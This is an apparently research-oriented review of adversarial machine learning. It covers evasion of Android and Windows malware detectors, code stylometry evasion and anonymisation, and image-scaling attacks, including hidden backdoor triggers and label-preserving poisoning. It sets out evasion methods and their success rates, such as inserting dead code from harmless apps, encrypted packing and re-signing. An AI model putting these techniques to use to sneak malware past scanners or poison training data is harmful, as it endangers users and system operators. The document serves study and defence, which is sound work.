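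Herzog and colleagues found little or no decline in the five methods they tested on older collections. The definition of malware may account for part of the difference. In Hypercube, an app counts as malicious if two VirusTotal scanners flag it, whereas the 2019–2021 collection requires 15, which leaves out the doubtful cases. A detector's reported quality therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and Liu and colleagues point out that the field has not agreed on a standard one.

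All ten detectors in the Hypercube test used Drebin's features, so the test cannot show how much of the decline is due to the features and how much to the classifiers. Adding more of the same kind of training data is unlikely to fix the decline. *LAMD* (2025), which proposes using language models to detect malware, reports that extra training apps improved detection of similar apps but not of those that had drifted far from the training data.

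## Can malware be disguised from a classifier and still work?

A real attacker has to change about fifteen features in a working app to evade Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin, compared with two for the original. No general procedure turns an altered feature vector back into a program, because a vector can correspond to many apps or, in many cases, to none.

Attackers can disguise images more easily than malware, because they can change any pixel independently of the others and use a neural network's gradient to compute how each pixel affects the result. Drebin's feature extraction has no gradient, because a string is either present in an app or absent.

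### What counts as a successful disguise

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formally described attacks on real objects, including apps, documents, images and recordings, in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They worked in London and received comments on early drafts from Konrad Rieck and Erwin Quiring. Quiring and Daniel Arp later co-wrote an extended version with the same title (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025).

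Feature extraction φ maps an object z, such as an app, to a feature vector x = φ(z). A transformation T turns z into a new object T(z), and attackers can chain several transformations. They want the new object to get a negative score f, which means "harmless", but it must also satisfy four constraints.

| Constraint | Symbol | Requirement | Example for an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | 𝒯 | The attacker can make the change automatically | The attacker adds code but removes none |
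| Preserved semantics | Υ | z and T(z) give the same result in every test of a chosen set | The app still sends the same text messages |
| Plausibility | Π | A person who inspects T(z) takes it for a real object | The added code looks like part of a normal app |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Λ | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A that the defender may apply | A tool that deletes unused code leaves the app as it is |

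The second constraint relies on tests because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. A claim that an attack preserves behaviour is therefore only as reliable as those tests. The fourth constraint, called "absent artifacts" in the abstract of the extended version, rules out some simple attacks. An earlier attack on Android detectors only added entries to the manifest, and Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could detect and remove permissions that no code uses.

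Together the four constraints form a set Γ. They determine a set Ω of constraints on the vector, for example that features may be added but not removed. Ω can be looser than Γ, since some requirements, such as a normal file size, may have no counterpart in the vector. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise over T ∈ 𝒯: f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η), where T(z) satisfies Γ

Here δ is the change the attacker wants, and η stands for the side-effect features, which change only because the object has to satisfy Γ. Suppose the invented three-feature detector gets a fourth feature, access to the contact list, with a weight of 0.9. The malicious app scored 0.5, and adding a settings screen (weight −1.2) lowered that to −0.7. If the attacker copies the screen from another app and the copied code also reads the contact list, the score is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.2, and the detector still flags the app. Side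 effects can also help the attacker, and the same code can have different side effects in different apps.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when an attack exists. The first gives a necessary condition:

some δ allowed by Ω has f(x + δ) < 0

Any valid transformation changes the vector by some amount. Because Γ is at least as strict as Ω, Ω allows that change too. If no allowed change to the vector evades the detector, no modified app can evade it either. The second theorem adds a condition which, together with the first, is sufficient:

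for every δ allowed by Ω, there is a valid T with φ(T(z)) = x + δ

An attacker who can produce every allowed vector can also produce an evasive one. Attackers can come close to this with image pixels, but generally not with software. They need only one evasive vector that they can produce, though. In practice they have to search for it, either by approximately following the gradient or by trying changes and learning from the results.

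The theorems mean that a proof of robustness in feature space also holds for real apps, provided Ω permits everything a real app could do.

### Attacking Drebin with code from harmless apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their ideas with a white-box attack on Drebin's linear SVM and on Sec-SVM. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malware, and split them at random into training and test data. They chose a random split because, with newer apps in the test data, they could not have told whether an app evaded detection because of the attack or because of concept drift. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, Drebin detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM 4,108. They used only the detected apps as starting points for the attack.

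The attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into the malware. It selects pieces whose features, including the expected side effects, lower the classifier's malware score, and it stops once the classifier labels the app harmless. The copied code never runs, which is meant to keep the malicious behaviour intact. A condition that is hard for analysis tools to resolve hides the fact that this code is never used.

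Every app that Pierazzi and colleagues built evaded its target detector, but the software that inserts the code failed on about 10 per cent of apps when the target was Drebin and 20 per cent when it was Sec-SVM. These shares rose to 15 and 27 per cent when the attack aimed for a clearly negative score. The researchers excluded the failures from their success rate because they attributed them to bugs in a research prototype. If failures count, the attack succeeded on 73 to 90 per cent of the detected malware. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

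The attack had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but this made little difference to the attacker, because one piece of added code can bring in fifteen features at once. Apps that evaded Sec-SVM had much the same overall statistics as those that evaded the ordinary SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as Demontis and colleagues did, overestimates the protection.

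### Do the disguised apps still run?

Pierazzi and colleagues checked their apps by installing and starting them on a simulated phone. In *DroidBreaker* (2026), Scano, Soi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 malicious apps and tested the results more strictly. They ran each original app and its modified version on a real phone, operated both in the same way and recorded selected system calls. A modified app passed if it did not crash, made all the original's recorded calls, and never ran the inserted code. The table shows the results for the original attack, two repaired versions, and a new attack by Scano and colleagues.

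| Attack | Apps built | Ran without crashing | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack on Drebin | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| After the first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| After the second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| *DroidBreaker* | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original attack produced no apps against Sec-SVM. For the version with both repairs, *DroidBreaker* gives 32 apps in its table but 38 in its text. Either number undermines the assumption that code which never runs leaves an app's behaviour unchanged. It is less clear why the original experiment went so much better, but part of the reason may be that Scano and colleagues used Android 11, which was released after that experiment.

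The repaired attack also had more side effects than its search predicted. On average, it changed 20.7 features per app for Drebin, compared with a predicted 5.0, and 26.6 for Sec-SVM, compared with a predicted 13.3.

The new attack makes small, separate edits, which either add a feature or hide an existing one. Scano and colleagues record the effect of every edit in a matrix E. Each column stands for an edit, and each entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 otherwise. If the vector t marks the chosen edits, the new feature vector is

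x′ = x + Et

with each value limited to 0 or 1. For a linear detector, the product of w and a column of E gives the edit's effect on the score, side effects included. Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible to know side effects in advance, but for Drebin a simple comparison of text strings was enough.

The new attack evaded both detectors every time. It changed an average of one feature for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, no more than an attack on vectors alone would need. For Drebin's features, turning a vector into an app is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. Evading Sec-SVM still requires about six times as many changes, but they are small and easy to automate.

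Scano and colleagues also tried a black-box version, in which the attacker sees the detector's score but not its inner workings. They allowed 40 queries per app and used malware from 2020–2022. Adjusted for apps that probably no longer worked, the attack's success rate was 88 per cent against Drebin, 87 per cent against Sec-SVM and 78 per cent against APIGraph, a detector that groups similar system calls. An older attack succeeded in 17 to 19 per cent of cases. On average, 27 per cent of the commercial scanners on VirusTotal flagged the original apps and 13 per cent flagged the disguised ones. Signing the apps with a new certificate alone reduced the share to 22 per cent.

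### A defence that combined many detectors

In 2020 a team from Braunschweig won the defenders' side of a Microsoft competition on detecting malicious Windows programs. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes their entry, PEberus. A defence had to catch at least 90 per cent of ordinary malware with a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent, and decide within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs and tried to disguise them well enough to get past the defences. They could submit files and see the verdict but knew nothing else about the defences. The organisers ran the disguised programs to check that they still worked.

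PEberus had three layers. The first checked for stuffing, such as filled gaps between the sections of a file, an unusually large appendix or duplicate sections. An attacker can add harmless content there without changing the program itself, which gives them much of the free control over features that the sufficient condition describes. The second layer combined six classifiers: four tree-based models with different features or training data, a set of signatures of known malware, and a monotone model, in which additions can never lower the score. The third layer compared files that had passed the first two with files that PEberus had flagged earlier, to catch attackers who submit one variant after another.

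An alarm from any layer was enough to reject a file, so an attacker needed one disguise that worked against every layer, but false alarms also accumulated. Quiring and colleagues considered keeping a record of harmless-looking files as well as flagged ones, but decided against it because the extra false alarms might have disqualified them. Monotone models generally detect less malware, and Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade them by reversing the method and inserting a little malicious code into a harmless app.

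Five attackers took part. PEberus let through 23 per cent of the disguised programs, compared with 58 per cent for the runner-up and 94 per cent for a standard classifier supplied by the organisers. These percentages cover only working programs that fooled at least one of the three defences, so they do not show what share of all attempts failed.

Padding files with content from harmless programs never worked against PEberus, even when a search algorithm guided the choice. Adding a self-signed certificate, which anyone can create, worked for 18 per cent of the files. Only one team, which had also built the runner-up defence, got all 50 programs past PEberus. The team encrypted each malicious program and hid it inside another program that unpacked it when run. PEberus inspected files without running them, so it could not examine the hidden program. Quiring and colleagues recommend also analysing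 programs as they run, though that would have been hard to fit into five seconds.

The winning attackers first tested their files on their own models and needed only 741 queries, so the third layer had little to detect. Most attackers relied on general knowledge of malware and did not systematically try to exploit the classifiers. PEberus withstood several independent opponents in the competition, but none was an adaptive attacker.

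### Hardened detectors in 2025 and 2026

A competition at SaTML 2025, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, tested Android detectors separately on altered vectors, altered apps and newer apps, again with at most 1 per cent false positives. The winner, *DeepTrust*, also relied on diversity. It arranges differently trained neural networks in a sequence, where each either decides or passes the app on. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) argue that a sequence is harder to predict than a joint vote, which gives the attacker a single score to push down step by step.

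Among the five entries, which included the original Drebin and Sec-SVM, *DeepTrust* beat the next best by a relative margin of up to 266 per cent on altered vectors and up to 217 per cent on altered apps. All entries faced the same standard attacks, so the competition did not test attacks designed around the sequence.

*REPLICANT* tested a wider range of detectors against a more flexible attacker. This attacker practises on a substitute detector and learns a general strategy for choosing pieces of code from harmless apps. It then sees the target's verdicts but not its scores, and may make 20 queries per app. When the substitute was of the same type as the target, the attack succeeded in 96.6 per cent of cases. It evaded DRMD, the most resistant of the seven detectors, in 90 per cent of cases and Sec-SVM in 98 per cent. The average success rate was 78.8 per cent over all combinations of substitute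 and target, which often differed in type, features or training period. Even choosing the pieces at random succeeded in 59.4 per cent of cases.

The attacks in *REPLICANT* work on feature vectors, using records of how each piece of code changes the features. If these records miss side effects, as the search by Pierazzi and colleagues did, or if some apps break, the share of working evasive malware would probably be lower.

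The same study examined adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks the detector and adds the successful disguises, correctly labelled, to the training data. The table gives the average success of white-box attacks after 15 rounds. The "greedy attack" is the one by Pierazzi and colleagues. For the last column, the defender trained with only half of the code pieces, while the attacker could use all of them.

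| Attack used in training | Learned attack | Greedy attack | Learned attack with new code pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% | 91.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 96.1% |

Training against the learned attack worked better, probably because that attack produces more varied disguises, but this training lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8. The protection also depends heavily on 𝒯, the set of available transformations, as the last column shows. The learned attack succeeded against detectors trained against it in 8.7 per cent of cases when the attacker had only the code pieces used in training, but almost every time when the attacker had the full set.

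Hardened detectors also have to keep up with new malware. Over three years, monthly retraining with 400 newly labelled apps raised their average F1 score from 29.5 to 47.9, but the success rate of a white-box attack rose from 0.1 to 19.4 per cent. When the monthly training data also included freshly disguised malware, the attack succeeded in 0.6 per cent of cases, and the F1 score was 49.0. But the attacker in this test kept using an old strategy. The 9.9 per cent in the table comes from attacks with full access to the hardened detectors, so the rates below 1 per cent probably apply only to an opponent who does not adapt.

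## Can programmers hide or fake their coding style?

Authorship attribution means identifying a program's author from its coding style. A classifier assigns the program to one person on a fixed list and needs earlier code by everyone on it. Like a malware author, someone who alters code to mislead the classifier must keep the program working.

### How a classifier recognises a programmer

These two lines of C++ print a list of numbers:

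```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    cout << a[i] << "\n";
```

Attribution methods extract up to three kinds of features from such code. Layout features describe its appearance, such as the four-space indentation. Lexical features are counts of words and symbols. Here, "int" occurs once and "i" four times. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest. One such feature is that an output command sits directly inside a "for" loop.

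Training data usually comes from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. All contestants solve the same problems, so differences between their programs mostly reflect style. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, collected 1,632 programs by 204 contestants, who had all solved the same eight problems. They trained two published methods on seven problems and tested them on the eighth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified the right author 90 per cent of the time using lexical and syntactic features. A neural network using only lexical features reached 88 per cent. Contest code may make such methods look more accurate than they are, since researchers have found that classifiers rely partly on unused template code that contestants paste into every file.

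Layout is easy to disguise. A classifier that used only layout features identified 27.5 per cent of the programmers, but only 4.5 per cent after a standard formatting tool had tidied the code. Quiring and colleagues therefore excluded layout features from their main experiments.

Attribution can help investigators trace malware, settle copyright disputes and detect plagiarism, but it also threatens people who have good reason to stay anonymous. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2024) are concerned about developers of anti-censorship software, whose pseudonymous work a government could compare with code published under their own names. They knew of no case in which a government had done this automatically. But in November 2023, more than 20 developers in China removed their anti-censorship tools from public sites at the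 same time, which suggests someone had pressured them.

### Searching for a disguise

*Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* showed in 2018 that programmers can forge another person's style by hand. Quiring and colleagues automated the forgery with a black-box attack that relies on the classifier's score for every candidate. An evasion attack succeeds if the classifier attributes the code to any wrong person, while an imitation attack must get the code attributed to a chosen person, which could put the blame for malware on an innocent programmer.

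The attack uses 36 small transformations that are meant to preserve the program's behaviour and look natural to a reader. The last column gives each family's share of the changes in imitation attacks.

| Family | Transformations | Example | Share (forest / network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 5 | Turn a "for" loop into a "while" loop | 8% / 10% |
| Declarations | 14 | Replace the number type "int" with the larger "long" | 14% / 18% |
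| Library functions | 9 | Print with "printf" instead of "cout" | 30% / 20% |
| Templates | 4 | Rename variables to match the target's habits | 38% / 48% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove optional braces | 9% / 5% |

The task is to find a short sequence **T** of transformations for which the classifier f gives the desired author y*:

f(**T**(x)) = y*

Trying one change at a time and keeping only improvements often fails, because a single change may leave the score unchanged. Quiring and colleagues used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method also used by the Go program AlphaGo. The search builds a tree in which each node is a version of the program and each branch is a transformation.

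Suppose we want the two-line program above to look like the work of someone who prefers "while" and "printf", and the classifier gives that person a score of 0.20. The scores in this example are invented.

1. **Selection.** The search picks a version to explore. At first there is only the original.
2. **Simulation.** It tries random sequences of up to five transformations and asks the classifier to score each result. Changing "for" to "while" leaves the score at 0.20. Changing "for" to "while" and then "cout" to "printf" raises it to 0.55. Changing "int" to "long" lowers it to 0.15.
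3. **Update.** The search adds these versions to the tree and passes their scores back up the branches. The "while" version now has two visits and an average of 0.375, and the "long" version has one visit and an average of 0.15.

The search then returns to selection. It alternates between the branch with the highest average, the one with the fewest visits and the one whose scores vary most, so it follows promising branches without ignoring the rest. After a set number of rounds, it adopts the first step with the best average, here the change to "while", and builds a new tree from that version. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have rejected this step. If the next search adopts "printf" too, the program becomes:

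```
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    printf("%d\n", a[i]);
    i++;
}
```

Evasion succeeded for 99 per cent of the programs that the classifiers had attributed correctly. Most disguises changed fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74 lines. For imitation, the researchers tested all 380 pairings of author and target among 20 programmers. When the attacker had two sample files by the target to copy names and habits from, the attack succeeded in 77 per cent of cases against the forest and 81 per cent against the network. Without samples, the rates were 71 and 69 per cent. An attacker who could not query the real classifier and practised on a substitute still succeeded in 52 per cent of cases against the forest.

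All the altered programs gave the right output on the contest's test inputs, but such tests can miss differences. One transformation, for example, stores text in a fixed block of memory instead of one that can grow, so a very long input would not fit.

Quiring and colleagues also asked 15 students and professionals to spot the disguised programs. Each participant saw three original programs for reference and then judged six others, knowing that three of them had been altered. They were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ninety judgements are too few to tell whether people do slightly better than chance, but the participants clearly did not find the task easy.

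### Why a wrong name is not anonymity

Quiring and colleagues warned in 2019 that their attack does not make a programmer anonymous. The attack stops as soon as another author scores highest, and the real author may be a close second. An investigator could therefore still find the real author by questioning the five highest-scoring suspects.

Horlboge and colleagues, including Quiring and Rieck, studied this problem. In their threat model, the attacker is an investigator who has training data for every suspect. The defender is the programmer, who does not know which attribution method the investigator uses.

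An attribution method A takes a program p and assigns each of n candidates a confidence, written A(p) = (c₁, …, cₙ). The program is *k-anonymous* if the real author's confidence equals that of at least k − 1 others and no single candidate has the highest confidence. With four candidates, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) hides the author completely. Since the programmer does not know A, Horlboge and colleagues also define *universal* k-anonymity, which must hold for every possible attribution method.

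They prove that no algorithm can provide this for programs in general. Suppose a method Y could make any program universally anonymous without changing its behaviour, and apply it to programs pₐ and p_b by two different people. If the two programs behave identically but their anonymised versions differ in any detail, some attribution method could use that detail to tell the authors apart. Y must therefore turn both into exactly the same text. If the programs behave differently, their anonymised versions must differ too. Hence:

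Y(pₐ) = Y(p_b) exactly when pₐ and p_b behave identically

Comparing two texts is easy, so Y would let someone decide whether any two programs behave identically, which no algorithm can do. The theorem rules out a tool that is guaranteed to protect every program against every conceivable method, but a tool might still protect many programs against the methods investigators actually have.

To compare such tools, Horlboge and colleagues relaxed the definition. They take the real author's confidence and the k − 1 confidences closest to it, and call this group N. The uncertainty score is

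u = 1 − (max N − min N)

For confidences of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0) and k = 3, the first candidate's group is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.3. The second candidate's group is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, which gives 0.9. A score of 1 means k-anonymity. As a rule of thumb, the researchers require a score of at least 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.97 for 30 candidates.

The uncertainty score can be high even for a classifier that usually names the right author, because some classifiers spread their confidence thinly over all candidates. On unprotected contest code by 30 programmers, the random forest had an average uncertainty score of 0.84, although it named the right author 69 per cent of the time. The neural network was right 75 per cent of the time and had an average score of 0.26.

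### When the investigator adapts

Horlboge and colleagues tested four kinds of protection: a tool that rewrites code in a uniform style, the 2019 imitation attack, and two obfuscators, Stunnix and Tigress, which make code hard for people to understand. Besides the contest code, they used real projects by 81 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Attribution is harder on these projects, and even without protection the two classifiers identified only 28 and 35 per cent of authors, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing.

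When the investigator did not expect it, Tigress worked best and reduced both classifiers to guessing. The imitation attack misled the classifiers on contest code but gave no protection on the GitHub projects, because its transformations suit contest programs. The 99 per cent success rate of 2019 therefore does not carry over to ordinary software.

The researchers then retrained the classifiers on protected code to simulate an investigator who adapts. With Tigress, accuracy recovered to at most 25 per cent on contest code and 8 per cent on GitHub code. With every other technique, it stayed above 50 per cent on contest code and 30 per cent on GitHub code, and was sometimes higher than without protection. For the uniform style and the imitation attack, the test files included the unaltered originals, so those figures do not measure how often the classifiers recognised the disguised versions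 alone.

Some clues remain even after strong obfuscation. For example, Tigress replaces a program's text messages with routines that generate them, but longer messages need longer routines, so message length can still be a clue. It also hides the names of library functions, but not the number and types of their inputs. Horlboge and colleagues removed such clues one by one, partly by padding all messages to a minimum length, and accuracy on contest code fell to between 6 and 7 per cent. They could do this only because they had the investigator's classifiers to test against. Obfuscation also makes code unreadable, which is a serious drawback for an open-source project that wants others to check and improve its work.

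The two papers are therefore compatible. Evasion is easy when the classifier is fixed, its scores are visible and only its top guess counts. A programmer who needs anonymity usually can't see the scores, and must stay hidden from an investigator who can retrain the classifier and check lower-ranked candidates.

### Attribution and rewriting with language models

A language model can rewrite a whole program in a different style, but the models tested so far often broke the code. When Horlboge and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite their contest programs, 11 per cent of the results contained syntax errors and another 37 per cent crashed or behaved differently. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, also found it difficult to keep code working. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only ten Java samples, and their classifier identified each sample's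 project, not its author. Current models would probably break far fewer programs. But an investigator could have the same model rewrite the suspects' known code and retrain the classifier on the results, so better rewriting alone would not guarantee anonymity.

Results for ordinary prose conflict. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4o's imitations failed to fool established authorship tests, and another in which more strategic attacks hid the author in up to 92 per cent of cases and imitated someone else in up to 78 per cent.

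Language models can also identify a program's author, and they need far less training data. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one sample each from 500 C++ programmers on GitHub. The model compared a program with about a dozen candidates at a time, and the best matches advanced to the next round. It identified the right author in 66 per cent of cases, at about $1.58 per program.

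Choi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on programs altered by the 2019 attack. The task was to decide whether two programs had the same author. The table gives the range of correct answers out of 100 across three differently worded prompts.

| Model | Same author, unaltered | Same author, one program disguised | Different authors, unaltered | Different authors, one imitating the other |
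|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79–94 | 28–56 | 76–98 | 75–93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67–89 | 13–32 | 84–96 | 88–96 |

Choi and colleagues call this a promising level of robustness, but the models were robust only against imitation. Evasion still worked in 44 to 87 per cent of cases. Warning GPT-4o about possible disguises raised its best result from 56 to 59. The disguises were designed to fool older classifiers, so an attack that used the language models' own answers might work better.

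Smaller language models trained specifically for attribution also seem harder to mislead than older methods. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested seven of them on code by 463 developers. Their attacks fooled an older neural network in 42 per cent of cases and fooled six of the seven language models less often. The more robust models drew on many kinds of clues, so changing a few clues affected them less.

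Attribution may not work outside contests and public repositories. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, trained a language model on contest code and on university coursework. The model did no better than guessing on coursework, with 0.2 per cent accuracy for 690 students on set assignments and 0.06 per cent for 812 students on open-ended ones. Dipongkor and colleagues found that programs shorter than about 200 tokens (the words and symbols a model processes) contain too little style to identify anyone, and that programmers who solve the same narrow problem tend to write similar code.

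AI coding agents add a further difficulty, because the person who submits code may not have written it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) distinguished five agents by their code and the descriptions submitted with it, with an F1 score of 97.2. *AgenTag* (2026) examined 6,618 contributions labelled as human in a research dataset and found explicit signs of AI authorship in 5 per cent. A classifier trained on such data may learn an agent's style instead of the programmer's.

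## How can an image change its content when it is shrunk?

An attacker can alter a large photo of a cat so that it still looks like a cat but becomes a photo of a dog when software shrinks it. Most image classifiers shrink pictures before analysing them, because a neural network usually accepts only one input size. VGG19, a standard network for recognising objects, takes 224 × 224 pixels, and most photos are larger. Someone who checks the original file therefore doesn't see the image that the network analyses.

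Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, discovered this attack. They made such "camouflage images" for several image classifiers and common web browsers. They also fooled cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent without being told how these services scale pictures. Quiring, Klein and colleagues in Braunschweig (2020) explained in *Adversarial Preprocessing* why the attack works and derived defences from the explanation.

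### Why most pixels do not count

Suppose a program shrinks a row of twelve grey pixels to three. Each pixel has a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies every fourth pixel and ignores the rest. If an attacker sets those three pixels to 0, the shrunken row is black, although nine of the twelve pixels are unchanged. In a two-dimensional picture shrunk fourfold in each direction, changing one pixel in 16 has the same effect.

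Other methods blend neighbouring pixels. They move a small window along the row s and compute a weighted sum at each stop. The weights form the kernel w, and the distance between stops is the scaling ratio β, the old length divided by the new one. The new pixel at position p is

d(p) = Σᵤ w(pβ − u) · s(u)

The kernel width σ is the number of pixels that the window covers. If the window moves further than its own width, it skips the pixels in between. Signal processing has long known that sampling too coarsely can produce false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker chooses the false pattern. They also give an upper limit for the share r of pixels that the scaling method considers, with h for horizontal and v for vertical:

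r ≤ σₕσᵥ / (βₕβᵥ)

When a program shrinks an image from 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224, both ratios are 4. The table applies the formula to the three software libraries the researchers examined.

| Method | Kernel width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pixels considered, at most | Kernel width in Pillow | Pixels considered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1 | 6.25% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 2β = 8 | all |
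| Bicubic | 4 | all | 4β = 16 | all |
| Area | β = 4 | all | β = 4 | all |

The attacker cannot change the kernel but can submit a larger image. At 2,240 × 2,240 pixels, a bilinear kernel of width 2 uses at most 4 per cent of the pixels. In Pillow, the bilinear and bicubic kernels widen with the scaling ratio, so a larger image does not help the attacker.

The share of pixels actually used can be much lower than the limit. Bilinear and bicubic kernels give no weight to pixels at a whole-number distance from the centre of the window, so a window centred exactly on a pixel uses only that pixel. TensorFlow centres the window this way whenever the scaling ratio is a whole number, and OpenCV does so whenever the ratio is odd. In the example, TensorFlow's bilinear and bicubic methods therefore use only 6.25 per cent of the pixels, as nearest-neighbour scaling does. An attacker who controls the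 image size can choose one that causes this.

### Two goals

The attacker starts with a source image S, which people should see, and a small target image T, which the network should receive. The attack image A = S + Δ has to meet two goals. It must turn into the target when shrunk, and at full size it must be indistinguishable from the source. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest change that produces the target:

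minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here ε is a small tolerance, and all brightness values must stay between 0 and 255. Scaling only adds up weighted pixels, so standard optimisation software can solve this problem.

The formula does not include the neural network, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the network's input size. There are few common combinations to try, and Xiao and colleagues showed how to find the right one by querying the system. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the errors of a particular model, but here the network receives a real picture of a dog and classifies it correctly, so the attack would work even on a network that withstood every adversarial example.

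### When people notice the attack

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 pairs of source and target photos, with scaling ratios between 2 and 10. The attack reached its first goal easily. VGG19 recognised the target in almost all the shrunken images, except with Pillow's bilinear scaling, where the attack succeeded in 87 per cent of cases.

For the second goal, 36 participants looked at attack images and said which objects they could see. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks went unnoticed once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants always noticed the target, because the attacker had to change so many pixels. At the time, TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine-learning frameworks, both used bilinear scaling by default. PyTorch used Pillow's version, so of the two, only PyTorch gave its users some protection by default.

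### Area scaling and the median filter

Area scaling divides the image into blocks and replaces each block with its average. In a 4 × 4 block of grey pixels with value 200, one black pixel lowers the average only to 187.5. To lower it to 100, the attacker has to blacken eight of the 16 pixels.

The researchers then tested adaptive attacks on this defence. One method changed every pixel in a block slightly, and the other changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the intended class, but parts of the target were visible in every attack image. The second method usually had to change around half the pixels, and never fewer than 28 per cent. Picking the source photo that most resembled the target did not help. An adapted attack on Pillow that limited the number of strongly altered pixels worked for one of 120 image pairs with bicubic scaling, where the manipulation was easy to see,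 and for none with bilinear scaling.

Area scaling can blur details that a classifier needs, and it leaves traces of the attack in the averaged pixels. These traces were too weak to make the classifier predict the class the attacker wanted, but they sometimes caused a different wrong prediction.

The second defence, the selective median filter, repairs the image before a vulnerable method shrinks it. The defender knows which pixels the scaling method will use. The filter replaces each of them with the median, the middle value, of the surrounding window, and leaves the other pixels that the method will use out of the calculation. At a ratio of 4, the window measures 8 × 8 pixels. A few extreme values hardly affect a median, so the attacker has to change about half the window to control the result.

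No ordinary attack got past the filter. VGG19 again recognised the original content in at least 99.6 per cent of the attack images, and the filter reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 1 per cent or less. Adaptive attackers could reach the target class if they changed enough pixels, but changing 20 per cent of each window left clear traces, and participants noticed the great majority of these attacks. A faster variant, the random filter, picks a random pixel from the window instead of the median, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images by up to 11 per cent.

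*Decamouflage* (2020) proposes detecting attack images instead, and argues that the Braunschweig defences are incompatible with existing scaling methods and reduce image quality. The random filter does reduce image quality, but the median filter hardly does. Compatibility is a fair concern with area scaling, since developers who switch to it may have to retrain their model. The filters avoid this problem because they run before the existing scaling method.

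### Hiding a backdoor

A practical weakness of backdoor attacks on images is that anyone who looks at the pictures can see the trigger. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid the trigger so that it appears only after the image is shrunk. An insider could use this to slip altered pictures of road signs into the training data. The trained network would then react to a sticker on a real sign, although nobody had seen the sticker in the data.

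The trigger was a black square. Altering 5 per cent of the training images made the network give the attacker's answer for almost every picture with the square. Hiding the square did not lower the attack's success rate, but close inspection revealed unusual noise in the corner where it was hidden.

They could hide a second kind of poisoning completely. Suppose the attacker wants the network to mistake one particular dog photo Z for a cat. The attacker blends a faint copy of Z into several cat photos X, which keep their correct label:

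X′ = 0.3 · Z + 0.7 · X

The dog is normally faintly visible in the full-size training photo X′, but with a scaling attack it appears only when the photo is shrunk. The full-size photos showed nothing suspicious, even on close inspection.

Xiao and colleagues had suggested two ways to detect scaling attacks. Both shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. Neither found the hidden squares, because these changed too little of the image. The better method compares how often each brightness value occurs, and it found 94.5 per cent of the images with a blended dog at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Its detection rate dropped sharply when the attackers adjusted the brightness values to match. The experiments used a simple network and enlarged versions of the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, so the 5 per cent may not carry over to realistic photos.

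### Detecting the attack

Area scaling and the filters stop an attack without revealing that it took place. Someone who publishes or downloads a large image collection may want to know whether it contains manipulated files. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared two approaches to detecting such attacks in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*.

The first looks for peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. A scaling attack produces these peaks because it changes pixels on a regular grid. The defender can calculate where they must lie. For an image that a program shrinks to 224 × 224, they are 224 steps apart. *Decamouflage* had counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, which turned out to be no better than guessing, because harmless pictures of objects with regular patterns, such as a car's radiator grille, have peaks too.

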